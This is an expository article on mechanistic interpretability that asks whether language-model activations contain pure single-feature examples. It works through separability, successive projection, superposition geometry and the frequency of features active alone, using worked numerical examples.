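# Whether neural network activations contain pure single-feature examples

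## What is a pure single-feature example, and why would it reveal a feature?

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the network by working out what those numbers mean. Much of their work assumes that the network represents each input as a sum of reusable parts, which they call features. One feature might stand for French text, another for the name of a city. Researchers don't know the features in advance, so they have to infer them from the sums.

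A pure single-feature example is an input on which only one feature is active. The network's activations on that input point along that feature's direction, so a researcher can read the direction from them without separating it from other features. If every feature had a pure example somewhere in the data, a researcher could in principle recover the whole list of features this way. Analysts of aerial images use the same idea when they look for a pixel that shows only grass, or only water, to learn how the sensor records each.

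### Activations, features and the linear model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation x, for each token position. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of a small language model where each activation has 512 entries, one per neuron.

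It would be convenient if each neuron had a meaning of its own, but often it doesn't. One neuron in that model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in that space which predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. The linear representation hypothesis narrows this to directions. In its strong form, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

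x = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zᵣwᵣ + error

Here b is a vector that is the same for every input. Each w is a feature, and its coefficient z, which is zero or positive, is the amount of that feature in this activation. The features with nonzero coefficients form the support of the activation, and the set of all the w's is a dictionary. Barez and colleagues treat this linear model as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, and they cite counterexamples in which features spread over several interacting subspaces. The idea of a pure example makes sense only where the linear model holds, because it means that the sum has a single feature term.

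The number of features r may be larger than the number of entries in x. Researchers call this superposition, and many suspect it is normal in language models.

Researchers usually find a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few dictionary directions. Its first half multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset to each result and sets negative numbers to zero, which gives the coefficients. Its second half multiplies the coefficients by the learned dictionary and adds b back. Each learned unit is called a latent. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients that pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

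Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction does not show that a latent matches a feature the network uses. If the activations do come from some true dictionary, Barez and colleagues call an SAE identifiable when its training recovers that dictionary and the true coefficients, up to reordering and rescaling. They regard identifiability as an unsolved problem for SAEs. Pure examples are attractive because they offer a way to determine the true dictionary.

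### Purity and separability

A pure example of feature i is an input whose support contains only that feature. Apart from error, its activation is b + zᵢwᵢ, so subtracting b and dividing the result by its length gives the feature's direction. The scale of wᵢ, which is usually considered unimportant, stays unknown because doubling wᵢ and halving zᵢ leaves every activation unchanged.

Few real inputs are likely to meet the definition exactly, so it helps to have a graded version. The purity score of an input for feature i is the length of that feature's contribution divided by the summed lengths of all contributions:

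purity score = |zᵢwᵢ| / (|z₁w₁| + |z₂w₂| + … + |zᵣwᵣ|)

The ratio equals 1 for a pure example. It uses the lengths of contributions instead of their coefficients because rescaling a direction changes its coefficient but not the length of its contribution. The sum leaves out the constant b. The denominator is this sum rather than the length of x because two contributions that point in nearly opposite directions can almost cancel, even though the input is still a mixture.

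Separability is the assumption that every feature has at least one pure example in the data. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) state it in matrix form in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*. The coefficients form a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. The data are separable if some r rows, where r is the number of features, form a diagonal matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal. Each of these rows has a single nonzero entry, and each feature has one such row.

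This assumption is demanding because it must hold even for the feature with the fewest pure examples. A million pure examples of French text don't help reveal another feature that never occurs alone.

### Purity is about the input, selectivity about the latent

Interpretability papers often use "purity" for something else. An invented example makes the difference visible. Suppose a dictionary has three latents, with directions of length one, and gives these coefficients on four inputs:

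| Input | Latent A: the word "Paris" | Latent B: French text | Latent C: quotations and code comments | Highest purity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" in a French sentence | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| "Paris" in an English quotation | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "maison" in a French sentence | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A comment in computer code | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

An input's row shows whether it is pure, meaning that it activates only one latent, and a latent's column shows whether it is selective, meaning that only one kind of input activates it. Latent A is perfectly selective because it fires only on the word "Paris", but it has no pure example here because the surrounding language or the quotation marks also activate other latents each time "Paris" appears. Latent C is a poor detector because it fires on two unrelated kinds of text, yet the code comment is a pure example of it, at least according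 to this dictionary.

Most published measures called "purity" describe one latent across many inputs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) defines a latent's "lexical purity" as the share of its strongest activations that fall on the most frequent token and its variants. Latent A would score 1. For images, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) defines "class purity" as the share of a latent's activating samples that come from its dominant class. A second version gives stronger activations more weight. Both papers' measures capture selectivity, so a latent can score high on either even if every input that activates it is a mixture of many features.

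Remote sensing has a graded notion of purity that is closer to the one needed here. Barbarino and colleagues discuss a "uniform pixel purity level", which describes a whole dataset and reaches 1 only when the data are separable.

### Where the assumption comes from

The name separability dates from a 2003 paper by Donoho and Stodden, *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) writes a table of nonnegative data, such as the brightness values of many images, as the product of two nonnegative tables, one containing a set of parts and the other the amount of each part in each image. Proponents of the method, which was then fairly new, had claimed that it finds the natural parts of objects. Donoho and Stodden asked when the factorization is unique and when it is correct.

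Their separability rule differs slightly from the one that now has that name. They considered figures with several movable parts, and required that for each part in each position there be a pixel that lights up only when that part is in that position. This is a condition on pixels, the coordinates of the data, so it doesn't require any image that shows one part alone. Their test set, Swimmer, has 256 images of a stick figure with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. Every image contains all four limbs, so none is a pure example. Instead of pure images, their proof relies on the dataset containing every combination of limb positions, which means that each limb is absent from any given position in many images. When they ran the standard NMF code on Swimmer, it resolved all 16 combinations of limb and position. The torso, which violates their conditions because it appears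 in every image, left ghosts in several of the recovered parts.

*Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Vavasis, 2012) describes both versions for text. If each topic has at least one document that discusses only that topic, the collection has pure documents. If each topic has at least one word that no other topic uses, it has pure words. Swapping the rows and columns of the data table turns either condition into the other. This swap is easy to miss in work on images because "pixel" can mean two things. For Donoho and Stodden, a pixel is one coordinate of a data point. In hyperspectral imaging, where a sensor records the light from each spot at many wavelengths, a pixel is a whole data point, so that field's "pure-pixel assumption" is the assumption that pure examples exist.

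Applied to a network, the original 2003 rule would require each feature to have a neuron to which no other feature contributes. Neurons like the one that responds to both citations and Korean text are a good reason to doubt that. For activations, people now have in mind the version about data points. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper on SAEs, assumes that each source has a datapoint at which only that source is active, and calls the assumption "classic, if limiting". Barez and colleagues write in their survey that NMF has a unique solution under assumptions such as that each feature "appears in at least one sufficiently 'pure' example". They don't quantify "sufficiently".

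Researchers disagree about how restrictive this assumption is, even in the fields where it originated. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011), which gave the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee for separable data, describes an approximate form of separability as "fairly benign" and says people believe it holds in many practical settings. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) calls methods that depend on separability "fragile" and says the risk that the condition fails in practice is sometimes considerable. *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about scenes whose pixels are heavily mixed. The optimistic view relies on a physical argument that a patch of ground is sometimes small enough to contain a single material. For activations,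 the argument would have to be about language and what a network does with it, and there is no evident reason why either should keep features from occurring together.

### Why pure examples sit at the corners

Even if the separability assumption is true, someone still has to find the pure examples, which are unlabeled but can be identified by their position.

In the simplest case, there is no error, b is zero, the coefficients of each activation sum to one, and the feature directions are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Every activation is then a weighted average of the features. With two features, all the data lie on the line segment between w₁ and w₂. With three, they lie within the triangle whose corners are the features. A pure example of a feature is at that feature's corner.

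A data point is extreme if it is not a weighted average of other data points. In this setting, the extreme points are exactly the pure examples.

First, a pure example is extreme, meaning it can't be a weighted average of other data points. Suppose w₁ were a weighted average of some data points. Each of those points is a weighted average of features, so their average is too. Because the feature directions are independent, the only way to write w₁ in terms of the features is with weight 1 on itself and 0 on the rest. The average weight on w₁ can reach 1 only if every point in the average has weight 1 on w₁, and any such point is w₁ itself.

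Second, a mixed activation is not extreme, because it is an average of other data points. It is an average of features by definition, and under separability each of those features is also a data point.

Only the second half uses separability. Without it, any pure example present would still be extreme, but some mixtures would be extreme too, and their position would not distinguish them from pure examples.

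The features' independence also matters, and it limits their number to the number of dimensions. Superposition removes this limit, so a feature can lie inside the region that the others span. *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues, 2020) points out that a search for corners cannot distinguish such a feature from an ordinary mixture.

### Finding the corners by hand

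Gillis and Vavasis analysed a family of methods whose best-known member is the successive projection algorithm. The algorithm takes the data and the number of features r, and repeats two steps r times. It first selects the longest vector in the data, then removes the component along that vector from every data point. The selected points, in their original form, are the dictionary.

The first step works because an average of several different vectors is always shorter than the longest of them, so the longest data point cannot be a mixture. After the removal in the second step, each data point is still the same weighted average of what is left of the features. One feature is now zero, but the others are not, because the features are independent. The vector that is now longest is therefore a pure example of a new feature.

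Two features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (1, 2), and let the data be three points, a pure example of each feature and the midpoint between them, (1.5, 1).

| Data point | Composition | Length at the start | What remains after round one | Length of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | pure w₁ | 2.00 | (1.6, −0.8) | 1.79 |
| (1, 2) | pure w₂ | 2.24 | (0, 0) | 0 |
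| (1.5, 1) | half of each | 1.80 | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.89 |

In round one, the algorithm selects (1, 2) because it is the longest point. It then removes that direction from the other points. For (2, 0), the inner product with (1, 2) is 2, and dividing by the squared length of (1, 2), which is 5, gives 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 times (1, 2) leaves (1.6, −0.8). For the midpoint, the multiple is 3.5/5, or 0.7, and the remainder is (0.8, −0.4), which is half as long. The algorithm therefore selects (2, 0) in round two, and has found both features without selecting the mixture. For r features, n data points and m entries per point, it needs about 6mnr arithmetic operations. Gillis and Vavasis also proved that it tolerates small amounts of noise.

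If we delete the pure example of w₁, the data are (1, 2) and (1.5, 1). Round one goes as before. In round two, only one point has anything left, so the algorithm returns (1.5, 1) as the second feature. The true direction is along the horizontal axis, so the returned direction is off by arctan(1/1.5), or about 34 degrees.

The mistake would not be visible in the output, because the dictionary of (1, 2) and (1.5, 1) rebuilds both remaining data points exactly. The midpoint is a perfectly pure example under this recovered dictionary, but under the true features its purity score for w₁ is only 0.47. Half of w₁ has length 1 and half of w₂ has length 1.12, so the score is 1/(1 + 1.12) = 0.47.

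Even with all three points present, a perfect fit does little to show that the dictionary is right. The dictionary made of (2, 0) and (0, 4) also rebuilds all of them, with nonnegative coefficients that sum to one: (1, 2) is half of each, and (1.5, 1) is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. The endpoints of any longer segment that contains the data also fit perfectly. Pure examples alone therefore do not make the factorization unique, and the survey's remark about uniqueness is slightly too strong if read literally. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* notes that Donoho and Stodden needed other conditions besides separability to prove uniqueness. The successive projection algorithm gets a single answer because it requires every dictionary entry to be one of the data points. This requirement leads to the right answer when the pure examples are present, but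 to a wrong one when one of them is missing.

Pure examples could in theory help a sparse autoencoder too, though their existence alone is not enough. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* takes separable data, adds one datapoint at which no source is active, and derives a sufficient condition for a dictionary with one source per latent to pass its test of optimality. When the directions are at right angles to one another, the condition depends on the ratio of each source's average coefficient over the data to its coefficient at its pure example. For any given source, the ratios of all the other sources must add up to no more than 1. If every source's average were a thousandth of its value at its pure example, the condition would hold for about a thousand sources. Pure examples are therefore most helpful when a rare feature appears alone and strongly, and much less helpful when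 it appears alone but faintly.

### Nonnegative coefficients, not nonnegative activations

The recovery argument above does not require nonnegative data or nonnegative parts, so it can apply to activations even though they can contain negative numbers. Classical NMF requires both, and Barez and colleagues are right that it does not suit activations. If we flip the sign of every number in the worked example, the data become (−2, 0), (−1, −2) and (−1.5, −1). All lengths and angles stay the same, and the algorithm selects the same two points in the same order. The original run also produced negative numbers, in the remainders after round one. Gillis and Vavasis remark that their assumptions do not require nonnegative data. Barbarino and colleagues drop the sign constraint on both the data and the dictionary, and observe that most proofs of this kind do not use it.

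The confusion is understandable, because the 2003 theorem of Donoho and Stodden relies on the parts being nonnegative to limit how far a candidate dictionary can spread outward. That limit is unnecessary when the data include pure examples and the dictionary has to come from the data.

Factorizations with signed features and nonnegative coefficients also work on real networks. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-nonnegative matrix factorization to activations from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, with 100 to 400 features per layer. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to sentences that expressed the feature's concept than to neutral ones, and the features were better than those of published SAEs at steering the models' output towards a concept. But the method is designed to reduce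 reconstruction error, not to find pure examples, so its success isn't evidence that pure examples exist.

Negative entries cause trouble only when the data are rescaled, which is necessary because nothing in a network makes coefficients sum to one. For nonnegative data, one can divide each point by the sum of its entries. For signed data, dividing by the sum of absolute values can fail because contributions cancel. Suppose the features are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and an input contains one unit of each, so its activation is (2, 0). All three vectors have absolute values that sum to 2. After division, the features are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), while the mixture is (1, 0), which is longer than either feature and lies outside the segment between them. The algorithm would therefore pick the mixture first. Dividing by a linear combination of the entries that is positive on every data point avoids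 this problem. In this example, dividing by the first entry works and puts the mixture at the midpoint between the features.

Rescaling cannot fix the problem caused by a negative coefficient. In the earlier example with w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (1, 2), an added activation with 1.5 units of w₁ and −0.5 units of w₂ lies at (2.5, −1), beyond the corner. The pure example (2, 0) is now exactly halfway between this point and the old midpoint (1.5, 1), so it is no longer extreme, and the algorithm selects (2.5, −1) in round one. SAEs rule out such cases because they set negative coefficients to zero. Networks may not, since the general linear picture in the survey by Barez and colleagues lets a feature's strength take either sign. If a property takes both positive and negative values along one direction, as sentiment might, the nonnegative model has to count it as two features, and separability then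 requires a pure example of each.

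## What changes when there are more features than dimensions?

Under superposition, a feature can still be active alone, but we can't always tell from an activation's position that it is a pure example. The recovery argument above needs linearly independent features, so it no longer applies once features outnumber dimensions. A pure example can then lie in the middle of the mixtures, and can even be the same vector as one of them.

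The calculations below use 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, or 32 per dimension. This ratio is realistic. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 24 published SAE dictionaries and 16 published weight matrices from a language model, which had between 4.5 and 85.3 directions per dimension. To keep the formulas short, we assume that b has already been subtracted.

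### Successive projection runs out of dimensions

Each round of successive projection removes one direction from all the data. The data has 768 dimensions, so after at most 768 rounds every data point is zero. The algorithm then stops, leaving at least 23,808 of the 24,576 features unfound.

When there are more features than dimensions, the algorithm can miss a feature even if the data contain a pure example of it. Suppose three features in a plane have length one and point 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that the data contain a pure example of each. All three are equally long, so the algorithm could pick w₁ first. Removing the w₁ direction leaves (0, 0.87) of w₂ and (0, −0.87) of w₃. If the algorithm picks w₂ next, nothing remains of w₃, and the algorithm never selects it.

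Gillis and Vavasis exclude this case by assuming that the features are independent. They also note that some slower methods don't need this assumption, including the one in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, so the limit comes from the algorithm rather than the data. But that method solves one linear program per data point, each with about as many variables as there are points. This is infeasible for the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, and even with unlimited computation, a search for corners would miss any features that aren't at corners.

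### Features that surround the origin

A network's coefficients can have any total, so we consider every nonnegative combination of the features. These combinations form a cone, and the pure examples of each feature lie on one ray from the origin. With two independent features in a plane, the cone is a wedge whose two edges are the features' rays. Each edge is an extreme ray, meaning that no sum of vectors from elsewhere in the cone lies on it. Extreme rays take the place of the corners that appear when the coefficients have a fixed total.

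The cone formed by the three directions at 120 degrees is the whole plane, so it has no edges. Nonnegative combinations of w₁ and w₂ cover a third of the plane, and the other two pairs cover the rest. Mixtures can then average to a pure example. For instance, the average of 2w₁ + w₂ = (1.5, 0.87) and 2w₁ + w₃ = (1.5, −0.87) is (1.5, 0), which is the activation that w₁ would produce alone with a coefficient of 1.5.

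In real data, the coefficients have an upper limit, so there are outermost points, but these need not be pure. If each of the three coefficients is either 0 or 1 and every combination occurs, the outermost points form a hexagon. Three of its corners are single features and the other three are sums of two features. All six are the same distance from the origin.

In the wedge, all the features lie strictly on one side of a line through the origin (or a hyperplane, in more dimensions), so there is a vector h with h·wᵢ > 0 for every i. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2010) proves that such an h exists exactly when the origin is not a weighted average of the features. In the 120-degree arrangement, the three features sum to zero, so the origin is their average and no such h exists.

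How likely is it that random directions share a half-space? Wendel answered this in 1962. Draw n directions in d dimensions independently from a distribution that is symmetric about the origin, and assume that any d of them are independent. The probability that one half-space contains them all is

P = [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. As Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, point out, this is also the probability of at most d−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin.

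Cover and Efron (1967) explain the proof in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*. They fix n lines through the origin and choose a direction along each by tossing a coin. By symmetry, all 2ⁿ outcomes are equally likely. The n hyperplanes perpendicular to the lines divide the space into regions. Each region contains the vectors h that work for one outcome, so the number of regions equals the number of successful outcomes. In a plane, three lines give six regions and eight outcomes, so P = 3/4. Four lines give eight regions and sixteen outcomes, so P = 1/2.

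At n = 2d the probability is exactly 1/2, because getting at most d−1 heads in 2d−1 tosses is as likely as getting at most d−1 tails. It falls quickly as n grows past 2d. For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, it is the probability of getting at most 767 heads in 24,575 tosses, when the average is about 12,288. That probability is about 10⁻⁵⁹¹⁷.

When random directions don't share a half-space, their cone fills the whole space and none of them is an extreme ray. Cover and Efron show that even when random directions happen to share a half-space, fewer than 2(d−1) of them are extreme rays on average. For 768 dimensions that is 1,534, or about 6 percent of the features.

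### Learned directions are not random

A network learns its directions in training, so Wendel's probability, which applies to random directions, is a baseline and not a prediction. Suitable directions avoid the problem however many there are. In three dimensions, for example, the directions (cos θ, sin θ, 1) for different angles θ lie around an upright cone. The vector h = (0, 0, 1) works for all of them, and every one is an extreme ray. Donoho and Tanner give versions of this in higher dimensions. They also prove that adding one shared coordinate, equal to 1 for every feature, to otherwise random directions greatly increases the number that remain extreme rays. But an extreme ray can still be hard to find. With 24,576 directions evenly spaced around the three-dimensional cone, neighbours would be about 0.01 degrees apart, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable.

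Some layers meet the half-space condition automatically if the data are separable. If a layer sets all negative numbers to zero and b is zero, every activation has only nonnegative entries. A pure example is an activation, so its feature must have nonnegative entries too, and h = (1, 1, …, 1) satisfies the condition. This argument fails if b is not zero, because subtracting b can make entries negative.

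Published dictionaries also differ measurably from random ones. Borobia and colleagues measured how much other features interfere with the best linear estimate of one feature's coefficient, and compared the average squared interference with the lowest value possible for a matrix of that shape. Random directions came within 0.05 percent of this minimum, while the 40 published matrices were 0.55 to 20 percent above it. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a language model were at most 0.65 percent above it, so most of the excess seems to come from what the network learned rather than from fitting the SAE, though this comparison rests on a single pair of models. These measurements don't show whether the directions share a half-space, because positive and negative overlaps both add to the squared interference.

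A linear program can settle it for any given dictionary. Choose a vector h and a number t so as to

maximize t, subject to h·wᵢ ≥ t for every feature i and −1 ≤ hⱼ ≤ 1 for every entry j of h.

The limits on h only keep t from growing without bound. If the largest t is positive, h defines a half-space that contains every feature. If the largest t is zero, no such half-space exists, and the solver can also supply nonnegative weights that sum to one and average the features to zero. A reader can check this by adding up the weighted vectors. The example dictionary gives a problem with 769 unknowns and 24,576 inequalities, which is modest by current standards.

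The test fails if any two directions are exactly opposite, however well placed the others are. A latent that never fires can also make it fail, even though its direction contributes nothing to the data, so researchers should remove such latents first. The test applies to the dictionary, which may not match the network's features.

### Rescaling needs the same half-space

Successive projection can fail when coefficient totals are unequal, even without superposition. Take w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (1, 2) again, and let the data be 0, w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. These are the corners of a parallelogram, so all four are extreme points. The mixture, at (3, 2), has length 3.61, while the features have lengths 2 and 2.24, so successive projection would pick the mixture first. Gillis and Vavasis rule this out by requiring coefficients to sum to at most one, whereas the mixture's coefficients sum to two.

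The remedy from the previous section still works here. Dividing by the first entry puts the mixture at (1, 0.67), between the features at (1, 0) and (1, 2). Superposition doesn't create the scaling problem, but it can rule out this remedy, which requires a linear function that is positive on every feature. Finding such a function is equivalent to finding the vector h. The three features spaced at 120 degrees sum to zero, so any linear function that is positive on two of them is negative on the third.

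Any nonzero activation can be divided by its length, but this destroys the information needed to search for pure examples. A weighted average of different vectors of length one is always shorter than one, so no rescaled activation can be an average of others, and every one becomes an extreme point, including the mixtures. They would all tie for longest in the first round of successive projection.

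### Two decompositions of one activation

With the 120-degree features, a pure example and a mixture can be the same vector. Because the three features sum to zero,

w₁ = 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃.

The coefficients (1, 0, 0) have a purity score of 1 and (2, 1, 1) have a score of 2/4 = 0.5, but both produce the same activation. Even if the true coefficients are (1, 0, 0), so that the input is pure, the activation alone can't rule out (2, 1, 1). Wang and colleagues prove that such alternative decompositions exist whenever the half-space condition fails. Some weighted average of the features is then zero, and adding any multiple of its weights to the coefficients of any activation, pure or not, leaves that activation unchanged.

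Even when all feature directions lie in the same half-space, a pure example of one feature can be identical to a mixture of others. If w₃ = w₁ + w₂, a pure example of w₃ is identical to an equal mixture of w₁ and w₂.

A limit on the number of active features helps much more. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* restates a standard result: if any 2s directions are linearly independent, no activation has two different decompositions with s or fewer features each. Otherwise, subtracting one decomposition from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions equal to zero, which independence rules out. In 768 dimensions, if any 768 directions are independent, s can be as high as 384. Under the same assumption, any other decomposition of a pure example would need at least 768 active features, because its directions and the pure example's single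 direction would together have to be dependent. Some of the SAEs that Borobia and colleagues examined use 64 latents at a time.

If the feature directions are well spread, other sparse combinations that fit an activation exactly are not a serious worry, but those that fit it approximately are. Activations contain error, and several directions that overlap heavily can closely imitate another one. Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. They describe how researchers tried to change the network itself by fine-tuning a language model together with its SAE while pushing the dictionary directions towards right angles.

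Sometimes nonnegativity rules out rival decompositions without an explicit limit on how many features they use. Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein (2008) show in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* that, under the half-space condition, a sufficiently sparse nonnegative decomposition is the only nonnegative one. How sparse it must be depends on how much the directions overlap. For n random directions in d dimensions, Donoho and Tanner find that such uniqueness is typical only when fewer than about 2d − n features are active. When n exceeds 2d, this number is negative, so even pure examples have rivals. By contrast, Wang and colleagues prove that if the directions have random entries of 0 and 1, plus one shared coordinate, decompositions are unique at any fixed ratio of dimensions to features, provided the active features are a small enough fraction of the total.

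All this is much easier with a known dictionary, but pure examples were supposed to provide the dictionary. If every direction is scaled to length one, the method is to choose the nonnegative decomposition with the smallest sum of coefficients, which is again a linear program. For a pure example, the correct decomposition has a sum equal to the activation's length. Any other decomposition has a larger sum, because contributions in different directions have a greater total length than the vector they add up to. In the example, the sums are 1 and 4. This works for any number of distinct directions in any number of dimensions.

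### How many active features can a linear rule tolerate?

Researchers often read a known feature with a linear rule, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. On pure inputs with coefficients of 1, this always works if the feature directions are distinct and have length one. With the feature's own direction w₁ as the weights, the sum is 1 for that feature and less than 1 for any other, so a threshold can separate them. When several other features are active, their inner products with w₁ add up and may cross the threshold even if the feature is absent.

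Borobia and colleagues calculate exactly when a linear rule for feature i fails, for coefficients that are 0 or 1. It fails when some weighted average of activations that contain the feature equals a weighted average of activations that don't. Solving one linear program per feature gives a number κᵢ, and a single linear rule can work for every input with at most s active features exactly when κᵢ is greater than s.

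At 120 degrees, κ is 3 for each feature. When at most two features are active, the first entry of the activation is at least 0.5 if w₁ is present and at most 0 if it is absent, so a threshold of 0.25 separates the two cases. When all three are active, the activation is zero, the same as when none are. So although this arrangement has no extreme rays and every activation has a rival, its features can be read without error if they are known and at most two are active.

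Borobia and colleagues also prove that if there are more than d + 1 features, no arrangement keeps every feature readable when more than about d/2 can be active, which is 384 in 768 dimensions. The 40 published matrices fall far below that limit. In each one, a test that takes less compute guarantees that at least one feature becomes unreadable once a certain number of features can be active. That number ranges from 13 to 45 across the matrices, and is 4 to 40 lower than for random directions of the same shape. These results are for the least readable feature and the worst combination of other features, so they don't show that linear rules usually fail.

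*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that recovering all the coefficients with a single linear map takes a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for a sparse decomposition can work with a number that grows roughly in proportion, so they can recover more active features from the same number of dimensions. With either approach, recovery gets harder as more features are active together, and an input with one active feature is the easiest case.

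### Anchor neurons

Donoho and Stodden's original rule is separability with neurons in place of examples. It would require each feature to have a neuron that no other feature affects. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this rule for a class of generative models. In that paper, an "anchor feature" is a coordinate of the data that depends on only one underlying factor. In a network these coordinates are neurons, so "anchor neuron" is a less confusing name.

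An anchor neuron responds to only one feature, so its activation gives that feature's coefficient, up to scale, at every input, even if the feature never occurs alone. A pure example gives the feature's whole direction, but only its coefficient at that one input. Moran and colleagues allow correlated factors but assume that each factor has at least two anchors with the same response to it. These anchors produce a recognisable pattern in the covariances of the data, so the anchor coordinates don't have to be known in advance.

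Under superposition, not every feature can have an anchor neuron. Each neuron can anchor only one feature, so 768 neurons can anchor at most 768 of the 24,576 features, or 384 if each feature needs two anchors. A few important features might still have anchors. This limit doesn't apply to pure examples, because we can use as many inputs as we like.

Zhou (2026) proves in *Complete or Sparse* that, in one setting with enough neurons, nonnegative activations and a preference for low energy force each neuron to represent exactly one underlying variable. Zhou also finds that when there are too few dimensions, the variables generally can't be recovered unless further conditions hold, such as sparsity.

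### Networks trained mostly on single-feature inputs

Most features can't have anchor neurons under superposition, but pure examples may be part of why superposition occurs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress n feature values into m dimensions and rebuild them. Each value was zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network multiplied the values by a matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, then multiplied the result by the transpose of W, added an offset, and set negative results to zero. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

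The expected error splits according to the number of active features:

L = SⁿL₀ + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + (1−S)ⁿLₙ

where Lₖ collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. As S approaches 1 with n fixed, L₀ and L₁ dominate. L₀ only penalises positive offsets, so the directions depend almost entirely on how well the network does on single-feature inputs. In one experiment there were five features in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time. About 20 percent of inputs then have one active feature and only 2 percent have more, so nine in ten of the nonzero inputs are pure.

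When only feature i is active, with value 1, the network's output for another feature j is wⱼ·wᵢ plus an offset, or zero if that sum is negative. A positive dot product causes an error, but with no offset a negative one does not. Training therefore tends to produce directions that point away from each other. Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles at 120 degrees, tetrahedra and, in the five-feature experiment, a regular pentagon. None of these arrangements fits in a half-space, so the conditions that make pure examples most common also remove the extreme rays that would identify them by position.

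If most inputs are pure, we could also find the features easily by counting how many activations point in each direction. Pure examples of one feature all lie on the same ray, while mixtures of two features spread out over the angles between them.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the tidy shapes were partly a product of the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and describes a regime in which the directions overlap while some features still have vectors of nearly zero length. An input that activates only one of those features is pure by definition, but its activation is close to zero and reveals nothing about the feature.

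Features that occur together produce a different geometry. In another of the 2022 experiments, the network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and all the features in a set were always active together. The feature directions within each set were nearly at right angles, while the two sets overlapped. Among inputs from one set, the feature directions are therefore independent and there is no superposition, as the recovery argument requires. But none of those inputs are pure, because each feature always occurs with the other nine in its set.

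## How often would a feature be active alone?

In Elhage and colleagues' five-feature toy network, nine in ten nonzero inputs had only one active feature, mainly because there were so few others. A language model may use tens of thousands of features at a single layer, so even if each one is rare, an ordinary activation can contain dozens.

### If features were independent

Suppose that features become active independently, and that feature j is active on a share pⱼ of inputs. When feature i is active, the chance that it is alone is the product of the other features' chances of being absent:

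P(i is alone) = product of (1 − pⱼ) over every j other than i

For small pⱼ, each factor is slightly less than e to the power −pⱼ. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so

P(i is alone) ≈ e⁻ᴸ, where L is the sum of pⱼ over every j other than i.

L is the average number of other active features. The size of the dictionary affects only through L how often a feature is active alone. L is 20 for a thousand features each active on 2 percent of inputs, and also for 20 million features each active on one input in a million.

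When an average of 20 features are active (L = 20), the chance is about 2 in a billion. When L = 50, it is about 2 in 10²². The chance falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time L increases by 1.

The approximation overestimates the chance that a feature is active alone when some other features are active very often. A feature that is active on 90 percent of inputs multiplies this chance by 0.1, but the approximation multiplies it by e⁻⁰·⁹, or about 0.41. SAEs learn some frequently active latents, including the "dense" ones in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which are active on more than 10 percent of inputs.

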